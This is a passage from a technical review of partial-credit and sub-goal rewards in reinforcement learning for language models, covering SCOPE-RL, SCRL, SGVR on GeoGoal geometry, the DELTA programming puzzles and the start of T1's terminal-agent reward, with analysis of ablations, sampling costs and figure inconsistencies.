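The SCOPE-RL experiments used Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, and 2,400 training problems from each of two collections, DAPO-Math and Big-Math. The teacher produced usable chains for 2,382 of the DAPO-Math problems and 2,251 of the Big-Math problems, with an average of 3.84 and 3.01 sub-questions respectively. The tests were GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions), 134 problems from MATH, and AIME 2024 and 2025. None of the tests supplied sub-questions, so what the model learned from practicing with sub-questions had to carry over to ordinary problems.

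After the first stage, average accuracy was 65.86% with DAPO-Math, compared with 55.80% for GRPO. With Big-Math it was 62.36%, compared with 53.58%. The DAPO-Math gain came mainly from mathematics, with accuracy rising by 13.3 points on each AIME and 10.5 on MATH, but only 3.0 on GPQA.

The developers also removed or changed parts of the method, again with DAPO-Math:

| Training | Average accuracy |
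|---|---|
| GRPO with outcome reward | 55.80% |
| No decomposition, dynamic sampling kept | 56.89% |
| Sub-questions shown, only the main answer rewarded | 57.63% |
| Sub-questions for every problem | 58.54% |
| Fixed difficulty labels instead of current success rate | 58.88% |
| Credit for each sub-answer independently | 60.19% |
| Full first stage | 65.86% |

Showing the sub-questions without rewarding the answers gained less than two points, so the teacher's outline alone was not enough. Using sub-questions on every problem also worked poorly, probably because the model got no practice on problems in their original form. Fixed labels have a related weakness because they can't change as the model improves.

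The method is sensitive to the success rate below which it adds sub-questions. On Big-Math, raising this cutoff from 50% to 75% reduced average accuracy from 62.36% to 54.24%, less than a point above GRPO. Lowering it to 25% gave 59.20%. The cutoff mattered less on DAPO-Math, where accuracy was 63.81% with a 25% cutoff and 64.10% with a 75% cutoff.

The gain is also smaller against a stronger baseline than GRPO. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a related algorithm, reached 61.60% on DAPO-Math with outcome rewards alone. Adding SCOPE-RL's first stage raised that to 66.04%, a gain of 4.4 points, compared with 10.1 under GRPO. Switching from GRPO to GSPO without sub-questions raised the score by more than half as much as adding sub-questions to GRPO did.

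The starting model also scored well below what it could reach in its reasoning mode. It solved 26.67% of AIME 2024 problems in one attempt before training and averaged 65.00% after the first stage. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives a score of 76.0% for the released model when it reasons at length before answering, with a much higher length limit. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to use abilities the model already showed in that mode.

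### Did the model learn to solve new problems?

Higher accuracy could mean that the model solves familiar kinds of problems more reliably but still fails those it could never solve. Pass@k with a large k helps to show whether it can also solve new ones. With 128 attempts per question, the first stage and GRPO both solved 90.0% of AIME 2024. On each half of AIME 2025, the first stage solved 14 of 15 questions (93.3%) and GRPO solved 13 (86.7%). The untrained model solved 66.7% of AIME 2024, and 66.7% and 73.3% of the two halves of AIME 2025. The sub-questions evidently did not narrow the range of problems the model could solve, but a lead of two questions in total over GRPO is too small to show that they widened it.

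SCRL's results are another reason for caution. On average across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and IMO-Bench, a set of olympiad problems, the model trained with SCRL solved 41.4% of the questions at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 36.8% for the model trained with GRPO. But the model solved 40.5% before this training, so most of SCRL's lead came from keeping abilities that were lost with GRPO. A model trained to imitate solutions by DeepSeek-V3.2, which wrote SCRL's sub-questions, solved 48.6%.

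Imitation did much worse with a single attempt, averaging 28.0% across seven mathematics tests with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compared with 30.9% for GRPO and 35.0% for SCRL. QuestA, which reveals part of a reference solution, averaged 32.0%, so making the model derive the intermediate results seems to work somewhat better than giving them to it. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, however, SCRL's lead over GRPO was only 0.7 points.

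### Are the sub-questions useful as rewards or as hints?

Results from SCRL and SCOPE-RL suggest different reasons why sub-questions help. Jiang and colleagues tested a version of SCRL that shows the model all the sub-questions but rewards only the main answer. It averaged 43.9% on five tests, compared with 44.2% for the full method and 40.3% for GRPO. The sub-questions therefore helped mainly as hints, and checking the sub-answers added only 0.3 points. The corresponding version of SCOPE-RL gained only 1.8 points, compared with 10.1 for the full method.

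One possible explanation is that SCRL always devotes half of its rollouts to the original problem. A model that benefits from the hints can immediately practise without them, whereas SCOPE-RL leaves the original form of a hard problem out of the update until the model succeeds at least half the time. The two methods also used different models, problems and tests, so this explanation is a guess. This uncertainty makes SCOPE-RL's ablation weak evidence that checking sub-answers helps in general.

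Keeping the questions together seems to help more consistently. When Jiang and colleagues trained on the same sub-questions as separate problems, the average across the five tests was 41.7%, compared with 44.2% for SCRL. The average also rose with chain length, from 41.8% with two questions to 42.8% with three and 44.2% with four, counting the original problem as the last. But Jiang and colleagues warn that longer chains are not always better, because one ambiguous question can block credit for everything after it.

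They also prove that the sub-questions' advantage in gradient information grows as success on the original problem becomes rarer. The proof assumes that the model answers the earlier sub-questions correctly some of the time, and its lower bound uses only the signal from the first sub-question. It therefore shows that the sub-questions provide a signal to learn from, but not that learning from it will lead to a solution of the original problem.

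### Equal updates, unequal sampling

The SCOPE-RL paper describes the method's compute as matched to GRPO's because each problem contributes eight rollouts to an update under either method. The learning step is matched, but SCOPE-RL does more sampling. A problem that receives sub-questions needs 16 rollouts, and the trainer discards the first eight. Each batch contains 48 problems, so GRPO generates 384 rollouts. If half the problems receive sub-questions, SCOPE-RL generates 576, or 50% more.

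The extra sampling is easy to justify on a zero-reward problem, because the discarded group provided no training signal. It is harder to justify when the model solves a problem a quarter of the time. About 79% of groups then have one to three successes, and SCOPE-RL discards them all and samples again, even though they are enough for an ordinary GRPO update.

The matched budget also excludes the work of the teacher, which, like TD-Grokking's guide, supplies information that plain GRPO never receives. The experiments fix the number of rollouts per update and compare final accuracy, so they do not show that SCOPE-RL needs fewer rollouts. SCOPE-RL produced a signal in a larger share of its groups during training, but that share excludes the groups it had discarded.

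SCRL avoids sampling twice by dividing the usual eight rollouts into four with sub-questions and four without. It solved more of its training problems at least once than GRPO did with the same number of rollouts, even when Jiang and colleagues counted only attempts at the original problem. This is better evidence of sample efficiency, but SCRL's average response was longer (1,752 tokens compared with 1,161), and they did not measure how many tokens each method needed to reach the same score.

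### Grading the solutions that succeed

SCOPE-RL's second stage drops the sub-questions and compares correct solutions by quality. A language model labels each step as useful, mechanical, redundant, an unnecessary reversal or an error, and the reward favours short solutions with many useful steps. Wrong answers earn zero. Because correct solutions can earn different rewards, there can be a training signal even when all eight rollouts succeed. On DAPO-Math, average accuracy rose only from 65.86% to 66.35%, while solutions became about 16% shorter. On the first half of AIME 2025, the number of questions the model solved in 128 attempts fell from 14 to 12 out of 15.

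## Geometry problems with numeric milestones (SGVR)

SCOPE-RL gets its intermediate answers from a teacher model, so some of them may be wrong. In plane geometry, a program can generate a problem together with its proof and every intermediate result, so the reference answers are proven. In *Milestones over Outcome*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) used such a program to build GeoGoal, a set of geometry problems with checkable steps. They also introduced Sub-Goal Verifiable Reward (SGVR), which is based on the fraction of steps a model gets right. In their most useful experiment, they trained the same models on the same problems with three different rewards.

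### From a proof to a list of numbers

*TrustGeoGen* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the program that generates the problems. The program starts from one of 46 basic figures with random measurements and adds points, lines and circles one at a time. Each addition has a precondition. For example, the program can draw a perpendicular from A to line BC only if the three points do not lie on one line. It then applies a fixed list of theorems to the known facts, adds the facts that follow, and repeats until nothing new appears. Any derived fact can become the goal of a problem. The program traces that fact back to the given ones to obtain a proof, and keeps the problem only if the proof is long enough and uses enough of the given facts.

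GeoGoal turns each fact in the proof into a quantity that a model can compute:

| Fact in the proof | Quantity | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AB and CD are equally long | AB/CD | 1 |
| AB is perpendicular to CD | Angle between them | 90 |
| AB is parallel to CD | Angle between them | 0 |
| Two angles are equal | Their difference | 0 |
| A, B, C and D lie on a circle | Sum of opposite angles | 180 |
| AB : CD equals EF : GH | (AB/CD)/(EF/GH) | 1 |

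The model receives the description and the full list of quantities in order, ending with the original question. The 256 test problems tend to have longer proofs than the 256 training problems. *Draw2Think* (Hu, Du and colleagues, 2026), which later used GeoGoal to test a different system, reports 7,395 quantities in 256 problems, with 11 to 66 per problem and an average of about 29.

A correct number is weaker evidence than a lemma Lean has accepted, because the model may have reached the number without a valid argument. Turning a fact into a number can also lose information. For example, "M is the midpoint of AB" becomes AM/MB = 1, which is true of any point equally far from A and B.

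Many of the numbers are also easy to guess. Hu and colleagues found that 6,551 of the 7,395 answers, or 89%, are 0, 1, 90 or 180. Many questions ask for a difference between two angles, which is always 0, or a ratio of two ratios, which is always 1. A model that learned these two rules could answer such questions without looking at the figure. The same rules give the final answer in at least five of the six problems that Hu and colleagues print in full.

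### Right answers with wrong steps

Chen and colleagues measure the share of sub-goals a model gets right, the share of problems on which it gets every sub-goal right, and its accuracy on the final answer alone. These can differ widely:

| Model | Sub-goals right | Problems with all right | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7% | 44.5% | 82.8% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 37.1% | 84.0% |
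| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.5% | 2.3% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 44.8% | 31.6% | 42.6% |

A model that gets every sub-goal of a problem right also gets the final answer right, so Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right final answer on 38.3% of the problems while getting at least one earlier sub-goal wrong. Some of these answers may be guesses, and others may come from a valid solution that did not need the missed sub-goal.

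The low figures for complete success partly reflect the length of the lists. If a model got each of 29 sub-goals right 88.7% of the time, independently, it would get all of them right on only about 3% of problems. Gemini got all of them right on 44.5%, so its mistakes must have been concentrated in some of the problems. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got more sub-goals right than Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking but completed far fewer problems, because its mistakes were spread more widely.

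### What the fractional reward reinforces

With n sub-goals, the SGVR reward is

R = (number of correct sub-goals)/n

Each correct sub-goal counts equally, and credit does not stop at the first error as it does in SCOPE-RL. Training uses GRPO with eight rollouts per problem. Here is a made-up group of four rollouts on a problem with 20 sub-goals, with the advantages that GRPO would compute from each reward:

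| Sub-goals right | Final answer | Advantage, final-answer reward | Advantage, all-or-nothing reward | Advantage, fractional reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Wrong | −0.58 | 0 | −1.41 |
| 14 | Right | +1.73 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | Wrong | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | Wrong | −0.58 | 0 | +1.41 |

The all-or-nothing reward requires all 20 sub-goals, so every rollout in this group scores zero and the reward provides no training signal. The other two rewards reinforce different rollouts. The fractional reward favours the one that got 18 sub-goals right but the final answer wrong, because the final answer makes up only a twentieth of the total. On an average GeoGoal problem it would be about 3%. SGVR therefore assumes that a model that gets better at intermediate results will also get better at final answers. Like an outcome reward, it also does not solve credit assignment within a rollout.

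### Comparing the three rewards

Chen and colleagues trained the 7-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes both images and text. They tested them on GeoGoal, six other sets of geometry scores, two mathematics tests and two tests of general reasoning. The overall average gives equal weight to geometry, mathematics and reasoning:

| Reward | 7B average | 3B average |
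|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 33.7% | 30.6% |
| Final answer | 35.7% | 34.3% |
| All-or-nothing | 38.3% | 32.7% |
| Fractional | 40.5% | 37.2% |

The fractional reward gave the best average for both models. The 7B model trained with it scored 7.2 points higher in geometry, 4.6 in mathematics and 2.7 in general reasoning than the 7B model trained on final answers. This is the relevant comparison for judging sub-goals, because both versions had the same reinforcement learning on the same 256 problems. The paper's headline gains of 9.7, 8.0 and 2.8 points are over the untrained model. The result doesn't depend on GRPO. With proximal policy optimization instead, the fractional reward led to averages of 39.0% and 37.3%.

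The final-answer reward was not especially sparse here. The untrained 7B model answered 43.4% of the final questions in the test set correctly. At that rate, if all problems were equally hard, about 99% of groups of eight would contain both correct and incorrect answers. The experiment therefore tests how informative the reward is, and provides little evidence about whether sub-goals can help a model learn from problems where it would otherwise get no reward.

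Sparsity may explain why the all-or-nothing reward worked worse for the smaller model. Before training, the 7B model got every sub-goal right on 2.3% of the test problems, and the 3B model on 0.8%. At those rates, only about 17% and 6% of groups, respectively, would contain a complete success. The training problems are probably somewhat easier, but the 3B model would still have had much less to learn from. For the 7B model, the all-or-nothing reward did better than the final-answer reward even though it was much harder to earn, perhaps because a lucky guess can earn the final-answer reward but is unlikely to get every sub-goal right. This explanation is uncertain, because nearly all of that lead came from the mathematics and reasoning tests.

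On some tests, the 7B model scored higher when trained with the all-or-nothing reward than with the fractional one, including the mathematics test MATH-500 (65.6% against 63.2%) and LiveBench's reasoning questions (25.0% against 20.0%). Some of the tests are also small. The AMC competition set, which makes up half of the mathematics average, has 83 problems, so the 7B model's gain of 12.1 points over its untrained version amounts to ten more problems solved.

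### Duplicate figures and a weighted average

Some of the figures in the reward comparison look like copying errors. With the final-answer reward, both model sizes have identical GeoGoal results, with 79.1% of sub-goals right, 5.9% of problems fully right, and a ratio of 7.4% between the two. With the all-or-nothing reward, both sizes also have 9.4% of problems fully right. One matching figure could be a coincidence, but two models of different sizes are unlikely to match on both the share of sub-goals and the share of complete problems. At least one of the GeoGoal results for final-answer training is therefore probably wrong, and the paper's averages include these figures.

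GeoGoal also has a large influence on the geometry average. All three GeoGoal measures count separately, so they make up three of the nine scores in it. One can check how much this matters by leaving GeoGoal out and recalculating the overall averages:

| Reward | 7B, without GeoGoal | 3B, without GeoGoal |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 36.6% | 33.6% |
| Final answer | 37.1% | 35.4% |
| All-or-nothing | 39.2% | 33.7% |
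| Fractional | 41.6% | 37.8% |

The order is the same for both models, so the conclusion holds even if the duplicate GeoGoal figures are wrong. The two sizes also have identical final-answer scores on AMC (31.3%) and LiveBench (17.5%). These matches might be coincidences, since both scores are based on a fairly small number of correct answers, but they are another reason to treat the exact size of the lead with caution.

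On the six outside geometry scores, the fractional reward raised the 7B model's average from 45.5% to 49.6%, a gain of about four points rather than the headline 9.7. Final-answer training lowered the average to 43.4%. That drop comes from a single test, GeoPQA-Valid, where the score fell from 57.0% to 42.6%. Without that test, final-answer training made almost no difference, and the fractional reward was still about four points ahead. The outside tests matter most here because they use ordinary questions without a list of sub-goals, so the rules for guessing GeoGoal's answers would not help much.

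### Does a model need every sub-goal?

Another experiment masked a random 30%, 50% or 70% of the sub-goals during training, or all of them except the final answer. The 7B model's average over five tests fell steadily, from 37.01% with every sub-goal to 33.49% with only the final answer.

LiveBench was an exception: its best score came when 30% of the sub-goals were masked. Chen and colleagues suggest that a few important milestones may carry over to other subjects better than a dense list of geometric steps. Random masking can't test this properly, because it removes important and trivial sub-goals alike. Comparing, say, ten carefully chosen sub-goals with ten random ones would show whether quality matters as well as number.

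### Nearly right is not enough

SGVR raised the 7B model's share of correct sub-goals from 50.2% to 87.7%, almost the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. But the trained model got every sub-goal right on only 15.2% of problems, compared with Gemini's 44.5%. Under the fractional reward, a model gains little by fixing its last few mistakes. In some tasks, a strategy that never gets every sub-goal right can even earn a higher average reward than one that sometimes does.

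Some of the improvement on GeoGoal could come from easy guesses, because a model could reach a similar score while failing most of the questions that need a real calculation. Final-answer training also raised the share of correct sub-goals to 79.1%. If that figure is for the 7B model, most of the increase happened without any reward for intermediate results.

Some evidence suggests that the reasoning improved as well. A language model that judged the written solutions gave the 7B model higher scores on all 11 tests after SGVR training. The increase was 8.0 points on GeoGoal and 16.4 on GeoPQA-Test, but between 0.6 and 3.2 on eight of the other nine. The comparison is only with the untrained model, so it doesn't show that rewarding sub-goals improves reasoning more than rewarding final answers does.

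In *Internalizing Geometric Law*, Cabral, Pang and colleagues (2026) give partial credit to nearly correct solutions. Their model reads a description of a figure and writes a program that produces exact coordinates. A checker then measures how far the figure is from meeting each constraint, such as a required length or right angle. They give each constraint a score of e^(−r/0.1), where r is the size of the violation, and average the scores.

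A reward based on the total squared error can hide partial success. Suppose a figure meets 15 of 16 constraints exactly and misses the last by 10 units. With the settings that Cabral and colleagues used for comparison, the squared-error reward is about 0.00005 out of 1, while the average of the scores for each constraint is 0.94. Scoring each constraint separately led to a success rate 2.3 times as high on the hardest problems.

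However, if constraints were only scored separately, a figure that meets 14 of 16 would get most of the reward. The full method gives up to 6 points for the separate constraints and 4 more only if the figure meets all of them. A figure that meets 14 and misses two by a wide margin gets 5.25 points. Fixing both raises the reward to 10, compared with 6 without the bonus. The method also subtracts points for degenerate figures, because a model can satisfy many constraints by placing every point in the same spot. SGVR has no bonus for a complete solution, and adding one would be a simple way to test whether a bonus can turn more nearly correct attempts into complete ones.

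Another option is to make better use of the final answer. *Learning Where Outcomes Change* (2026) describes a method that samples several continuations from the same point in a solution and compares their final results to find which steps affect the outcome, without needing reference answers for those steps. Across nine geometry tests, the method averaged 76.04%, 3.43 points above ordinary GRPO. The gains aren't directly comparable with SGVR's because the models and tests differ. But part of the weakness of final-answer training may come from how GRPO distributes the reward.

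### Accuracy is not sample efficiency

One pass through the 256 training problems takes 2,048 rollouts with any of the three rewards. Chen and colleagues compare the models after training but do not measure how many rollouts each reward needs to reach the same accuracy. A model trained with the fractional reward might reach that accuracy in fewer rollouts, or it might need just as many and then continue to improve.

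*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) gives an example of the missing measurement. It divides the number of training steps needed to reach a target success rate with a sparse reward by the number needed with a denser one. In one experiment, the sparse reward needed about 1.8 times as many steps as a reward for progress. The progress reward came from a learned model that scored images of each attempt, so the figure can't be used as a measurement of SGVR, but the same calculation would work with GeoGoal's exact answers.

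## Programs scored by tests passed (DELTA)

The geometry models already got many final answers right before training, so an outcome reward had correct answers to reinforce. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tried partial credit on DELTA, their benchmark of programming puzzle families. On the family they studied most closely, the starting model never wrote a correct program, so an outcome reward alone gave it nothing to learn from. They first rewarded each program for the fraction of tests it passed, and later only for passing all of them.

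### Puzzles in an invented language

The puzzles come from Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape each one carries. Sun and colleagues replaced the game's picture grid with a small text language with two main kinds of node. A puller removes the first colour on the tape and sends the robot to a different node depending on that colour. A painter adds a colour to the other end of the tape. A program accepts a robot that reaches the end node, and rejects one that goes to the reject exit or loops forever.

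The model cannot have memorised solutions, because the language is new, Sun and colleagues wrote the puzzles themselves, and players' solutions to the original game existed only as images on old websites.

The main experiments used a family of problems called HAS, with 742 for training and 100 for testing. The task in each is to write a program that accepts a tape if it contains a given run of colours, such as BRRR (a blue followed by three reds). The starting model, a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, solved none of these problems in 128 attempts at each.

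### Three rewards on the same puzzles

All three runs used GRPO:

| Reward | Course of training | Programs that passed every test |
|---|---|---|
| All tests or nothing | No learning | None |
| Fraction of tests passed | Reward rose, then stalled after about 100 steps | Below 0.01% |
| Fraction first, then all or nothing | About 450 steps with little progress, then a sudden climb | Below 1%, then nearly 100% |

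Sun and colleagues call the sudden climb "grokking". The word originally described models that fit their training data early but did well on new data only much later. In DELTA, the late success was on the training problems themselves.

Each step used 48 problems with 16 rollouts each, or 768 attempts. The 450-step plateau therefore took about 346,000 attempts, roughly 466 per training problem. A thousand steps took about three days on 16 H100 GPUs, so the plateau lasted about 32 hours.

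These runs don't show how many samples were saved, because the strict reward alone never reached the same score. A comparison on another problem family, REGEX, comes closer to showing this, because the starting model occasionally solved those problems. There, the strict reward worked faster and more steadily after 100 warm-up steps with partial credit. But the warm-up used about 77,000 attempts, and Sun and colleagues did not calculate the net saving.

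It is unclear what the model learned during the warm-up. Part of what it learned may have been the programming language itself, because a program with a syntax error fails every test, while a valid program that does something simple passes a few.

### Why passing more tests can lead the wrong way

Here is a made-up set of ten tests for the BRRR problem. A correct program accepts BRRR, BRRRB, RBRRR and BBRRR, and rejects the empty tape, R, BRR, BRBR, RRB and BRRB. Consider three wrong programs:

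| Program | Tests passed | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects every tape | 6 of 10 | It never looks at the tape |
| Accepts tapes that start with BRRR | 8 of 10 | Four routes lead to rejection instead of further scanning |
| Scans the whole tape, but accepts as soon as it finds BR | 7 of 10 | One route leads to the wrong node |

The third program is one correction away from a full solution, yet it scores lower than the second. If a group of four rollouts contains three copies of the second program and one of the third, GRPO gives each copy of the second an advantage of +0.58 and the third −1.73, so the update makes the better design less likely. The strict reward would give four zeros and leave the model unchanged, which is preferable here.

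The tests can also make the strict reward inaccurate. Correcting two of the second program's four wrong routes would be enough to pass all ten tests, but the program would still wrongly reject BRBRRR.

Sun and colleagues give an example of the second program's fault. The untrained model's design for BRRR rejects a tape at the first unexpected colour, while the trained model's program goes back to an earlier node and keeps scanning.

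Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, looked for the same problem in ordinary programming tasks. In one task, the program must compute, for each position in a grid, the product of all the other numbers, modulo 12,345. One attempt multiplies all the numbers into one enormous integer and then divides by the number at each position. It passes 84% of the tests before it runs out of time. Another attempt is closer to the efficient solution but has a logical error and scores lower.

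To see how common this is, Li and colleagues took 392 tasks on which every rollout failed at least one test. A language model judged whether each failed program was close to a correct one or used an unsuitable approach. Both kinds were present in 318 tasks, and in 36.5% of these the best-scoring unsuitable program passed more tests than the best-scoring close one. In 57.4% of all 392 tasks, at least one unsuitable program had a positive advantage while a close one had a negative advantage. These rates depend on the judge's labels. In a separate measurement that did not depend on them, Li and colleagues applied a single update from each group and checked how much more likely a known correct program became. On average its probability hardly changed, because the rollouts pushed the model in conflicting directions.

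### Does the switch help on ordinary problems?

Li and colleagues also provide the most direct challenge to DELTA's recipe. They trained on 3,521 ordinary programming problems, with 1,024 attempts per step for 768 steps. In four comparisons across three models and two algorithms, partial credit changed the single-attempt success rate by +0.3 to −2.2 points relative to the strict reward. With 16 attempts, partial credit was always worse, by about two points. A third version switched from partial to strict reward after 256 steps, as in DELTA. It solved 40.6% of the test problems in one attempt, the same as the strict reward alone.

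Partial credit sped up early training with GRPO, but training with the strict reward caught up. The speed-up was much weaker with the other algorithm. By the end, the two rewards had produced models with almost the same abilities, since for 97% of training problems, either both models could solve the problem or neither could.

The two studies probably got different results because they used different problems. The models could solve many problems in the ordinary collection from the start, so the strict reward always had correct solutions to reinforce, while in HAS it had none. The HAS problems also share one method, so a model that discovers it on a few problems can apply it to the rest. The recipe therefore looks most useful when a whole family of related problems gets no reward. For a typical mixture of problems, the evidence favours the simpler strict reward.

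Other methods combine the two rewards throughout training. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) uses a reward of 1.1 for passing every test, at most 0.1 for passing some, and −0.1 for passing none. *RefineRL* (2026) counts the tests passed before the first failure and squares the fraction, so passing the first eight of ten gives 0.64. Both reward a full solution much more than a nearly full one. With GRPO, however, shrinking partial credit helps only if the group contains a full solution. In the BRRR example, rewards of 0.08 and 0.07 produce the same advantages as 0.8 and 0.7, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

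### Replay, feedback and easier families

Sun and colleagues tried to shorten the plateau in two ways. First, they used replay, saving successful attempts and adding up to three of them to the group when the same problem came up again. The climb then started earlier, but the model took longer to converge, probably because an older version of it had written the saved attempts. Second, they tested the program during the attempt. Once the model finished a program, the trainer inserted the failed tests into the text and had the model continue. Adding this to replay also made the climb start earlier, but training became less stable, and the model often repeated its wrong program after seeing the failures.

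Training on easier problems can replace the warm-up, but the choice of problems matters. The model first trained on three basic families, then on one of two about equally difficult intermediate families, REGEX or COMPR, and finally on HAS. REGEX problems require checking whether a tape matches a pattern, which is close to what HAS involves, and after training on them the model reached almost complete success on HAS. COMPR problems require reading the tape as a binary number and comparing it with a threshold, and after training on them the model's success rate on HAS stayed low.

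The warm-up was not enough for the harder PREPEND family, in which a program must put given colours at the front of the tape. Painters add colours only at the back, so the program has to cycle the whole tape round. Partial credit rose a little and then stalled, and the model never found a full solution.

The sudden climb appeared again with a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model on HAS, and with the original model on REGEX, where performance later collapsed as training continued. It also appeared on BouncingSim, a set of tasks in which the model writes a program to simulate objects bouncing inside polygons. Success on the training problems jumped to about 70% near step 200. The BouncingSim run used only the strict reward, because the starting model could already solve some of the problems, so it reproduces the plateau and the jump but does not test the value of partial credit.

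### Does training only sharpen existing abilities?

DELTA was a response to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the untrained models did better with many. On Minerva, a mathematics test, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. In another run, single-attempt success on the training set rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but does not add new ones. They found that training a model to imitate a stronger one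 did add new solutions.

DELTA's results are compatible with much of this. The run with only the strict reward failed, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. They also limited their conclusion to current methods and suggested that better exploration might change it, and the warm-up is a form of exploration. But DELTA's results contradict the stronger view that no such training can take a model from zero successes in 128 attempts to reliable success.

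A model that fails all 128 attempts at a problem may still be able to solve it. If the starting model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving each HAS problem per attempt, it would have about a 28% chance of failing all 128 attempts on all 100 test problems. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which training expands a model's abilities only if the trained model can solve a problem that the starting model could not solve in any number of attempts. No finite test can show that the starting model would never succeed, and a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so the practical question is how many attempts a solution takes.

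Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured this in a game where the usual tool sometimes stops working and the player has to switch to another. They trained very small language models from scratch, which let them control how often the models tried switching. Each run learned to switch for either nearly every rule or none. The best predictor of whether a run would learn was the number of groups of attempts expected to contain a successful switch, calculated before training. Runs with about 35 such groups had an even chance of learning. When switching was so rare that none of the original runs learned it, 15 of 20 further runs learned it when given four to eight times as many attempts.

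This offers a simple explanation of DELTA's plateau. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, 346,000 attempts would contain about 35 successes, nearly all in separate groups. The match with the earlier figure of 35 is partly luck, because the threshold depends on the learning rate, the model and other settings, and the success rate during the plateau could have been anything below 1%. But it suggests that a long plateau can be a period in which rare successes gradually accumulate. The strict reward alone might therefore have worked with a much longer run. Repeated runs would be needed to tell, because DELTA's published settings list a single random seed, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that identical settings could lead to opposite outcomes. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* also showed, on hard problems, that successes are not always enough.

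In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) attribute the plateau to gaps in difficulty between problems. In their theory, a model improves steadily when it trains on problems of gradually increasing difficulty, because each level makes the next one solvable. A large gap between levels produces a long plateau and then a jump. They saw the same pattern when they trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths.

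Other work supports parts of both positions. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that training mostly amplifies lines of reasoning that were dominant early on, which favours Yue and colleagues. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary RLVR changed pass@256 by −0.5 points on average across five models. When they added a teacher's worked solutions in three rounds, each covering about 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points. This is consistent with DELTA's finding that a model needs help to get past zero, though here the help came from a stronger model rather than from tests. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) supports the other position, reporting that standard RLVR did make some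 initially unsolvable problems solvable. It attributes falling pass@256 scores to overtraining on easier problems, which can hide such gains in an average.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can begin to solve problems it previously couldn't just by improving at single steps. In the earlier ten-step chain, raising each step's success rate from 50% to 80% made completing the whole chain about 110 times as likely. Such a model has only become better at steps it could already do, but a test with limited attempts can make this look like a new ability. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* shows that reinforcement learning can also teach a model to combine functions it already knows, including in longer combinations than it practised.

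DELTA fits this account fairly well. The untrained model's failed attempt at BRRR contained the right idea, which was to track how much of the pattern had been matched, but the program it wrote was incorrect. The BouncingSim results also fit. After training separately on features such as rotating containers, moving containers and gravity, the model solved 60–70% of problems in several new combinations, compared with almost none before. It still solved almost none of the special cases that called for a different kind of solution, such as a path that repeats perfectly.

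## A terminal agent paid per requirement met (T1)

Each attempt in DELTA was one short program. An agent in a Linux terminal types a command, reads the output and chooses the next command, sometimes for hundreds of turns before a program checks the result. An attempt that teaches the model nothing therefore wastes much more computation. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent, developed at Tencent from a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters, about 10 billion of which are active for any one token. Its reward counts how many requirements the finished work meets.

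### What a pass/fail result costs

Each task consists of an instruction, an isolated Linux system (the sandbox) with the necessary files, a hidden verifier, and a reference solution that the agent never sees. One task might be to search hundreds of past versions of a program for the one that introduced a defect, then repair it and prove that the repair works. A training step uses 512 attempts, each at a different task, and takes about an hour. The sandboxes run for hundreds of hours in total, but a pass/fail reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt.

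The tasks come from an earlier project by the same group, *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which produced 37,484 tasks at about five cents each by repeatedly extending existing ones. By the fifteenth round, the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved only 2.5% of sampled tasks within four attempts. Its attempts still passed about 17% of the checks on average, so a reward that counts passed checks can distinguish between attempts that a pass/fail reward would score as zero.

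Measurements on other agents show a similar pattern. *InfiniteWeb* (2026) ran four attempts at each of 4,000 website tasks. The four scores differed on 174 tasks with a pass/fail reward and on 767, or 4.4 times as many, when intermediate steps earned credit. Even then, four in five tasks gave no signal. In *Bench2Robust* (2026), which trains agents to recover from tool failures, 38% of the training tasks would have had no variation in reward without partial credit. Both results measure how often the model has something to learn from, but not how much it learns.

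### Counting assertions

An assertion is a single check, for example that a report exists and contains the right total. If an attempt passes P assertions, T1's reward is

r = P/20

Most partial-credit schemes use the fraction passed instead. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), for example, gives 0.25 for meeting 3 of 12 criteria. Yang and colleagues reject the fraction because passing 10 of 20 assertions usually takes much more work than passing 2 of 4, yet both would earn 0.5. Under their formula the first earns 0.5 and the second 0.1. They also describe an earlier version of the reward, which gives 1 for a solved task and otherwise 0.4 times the fraction:

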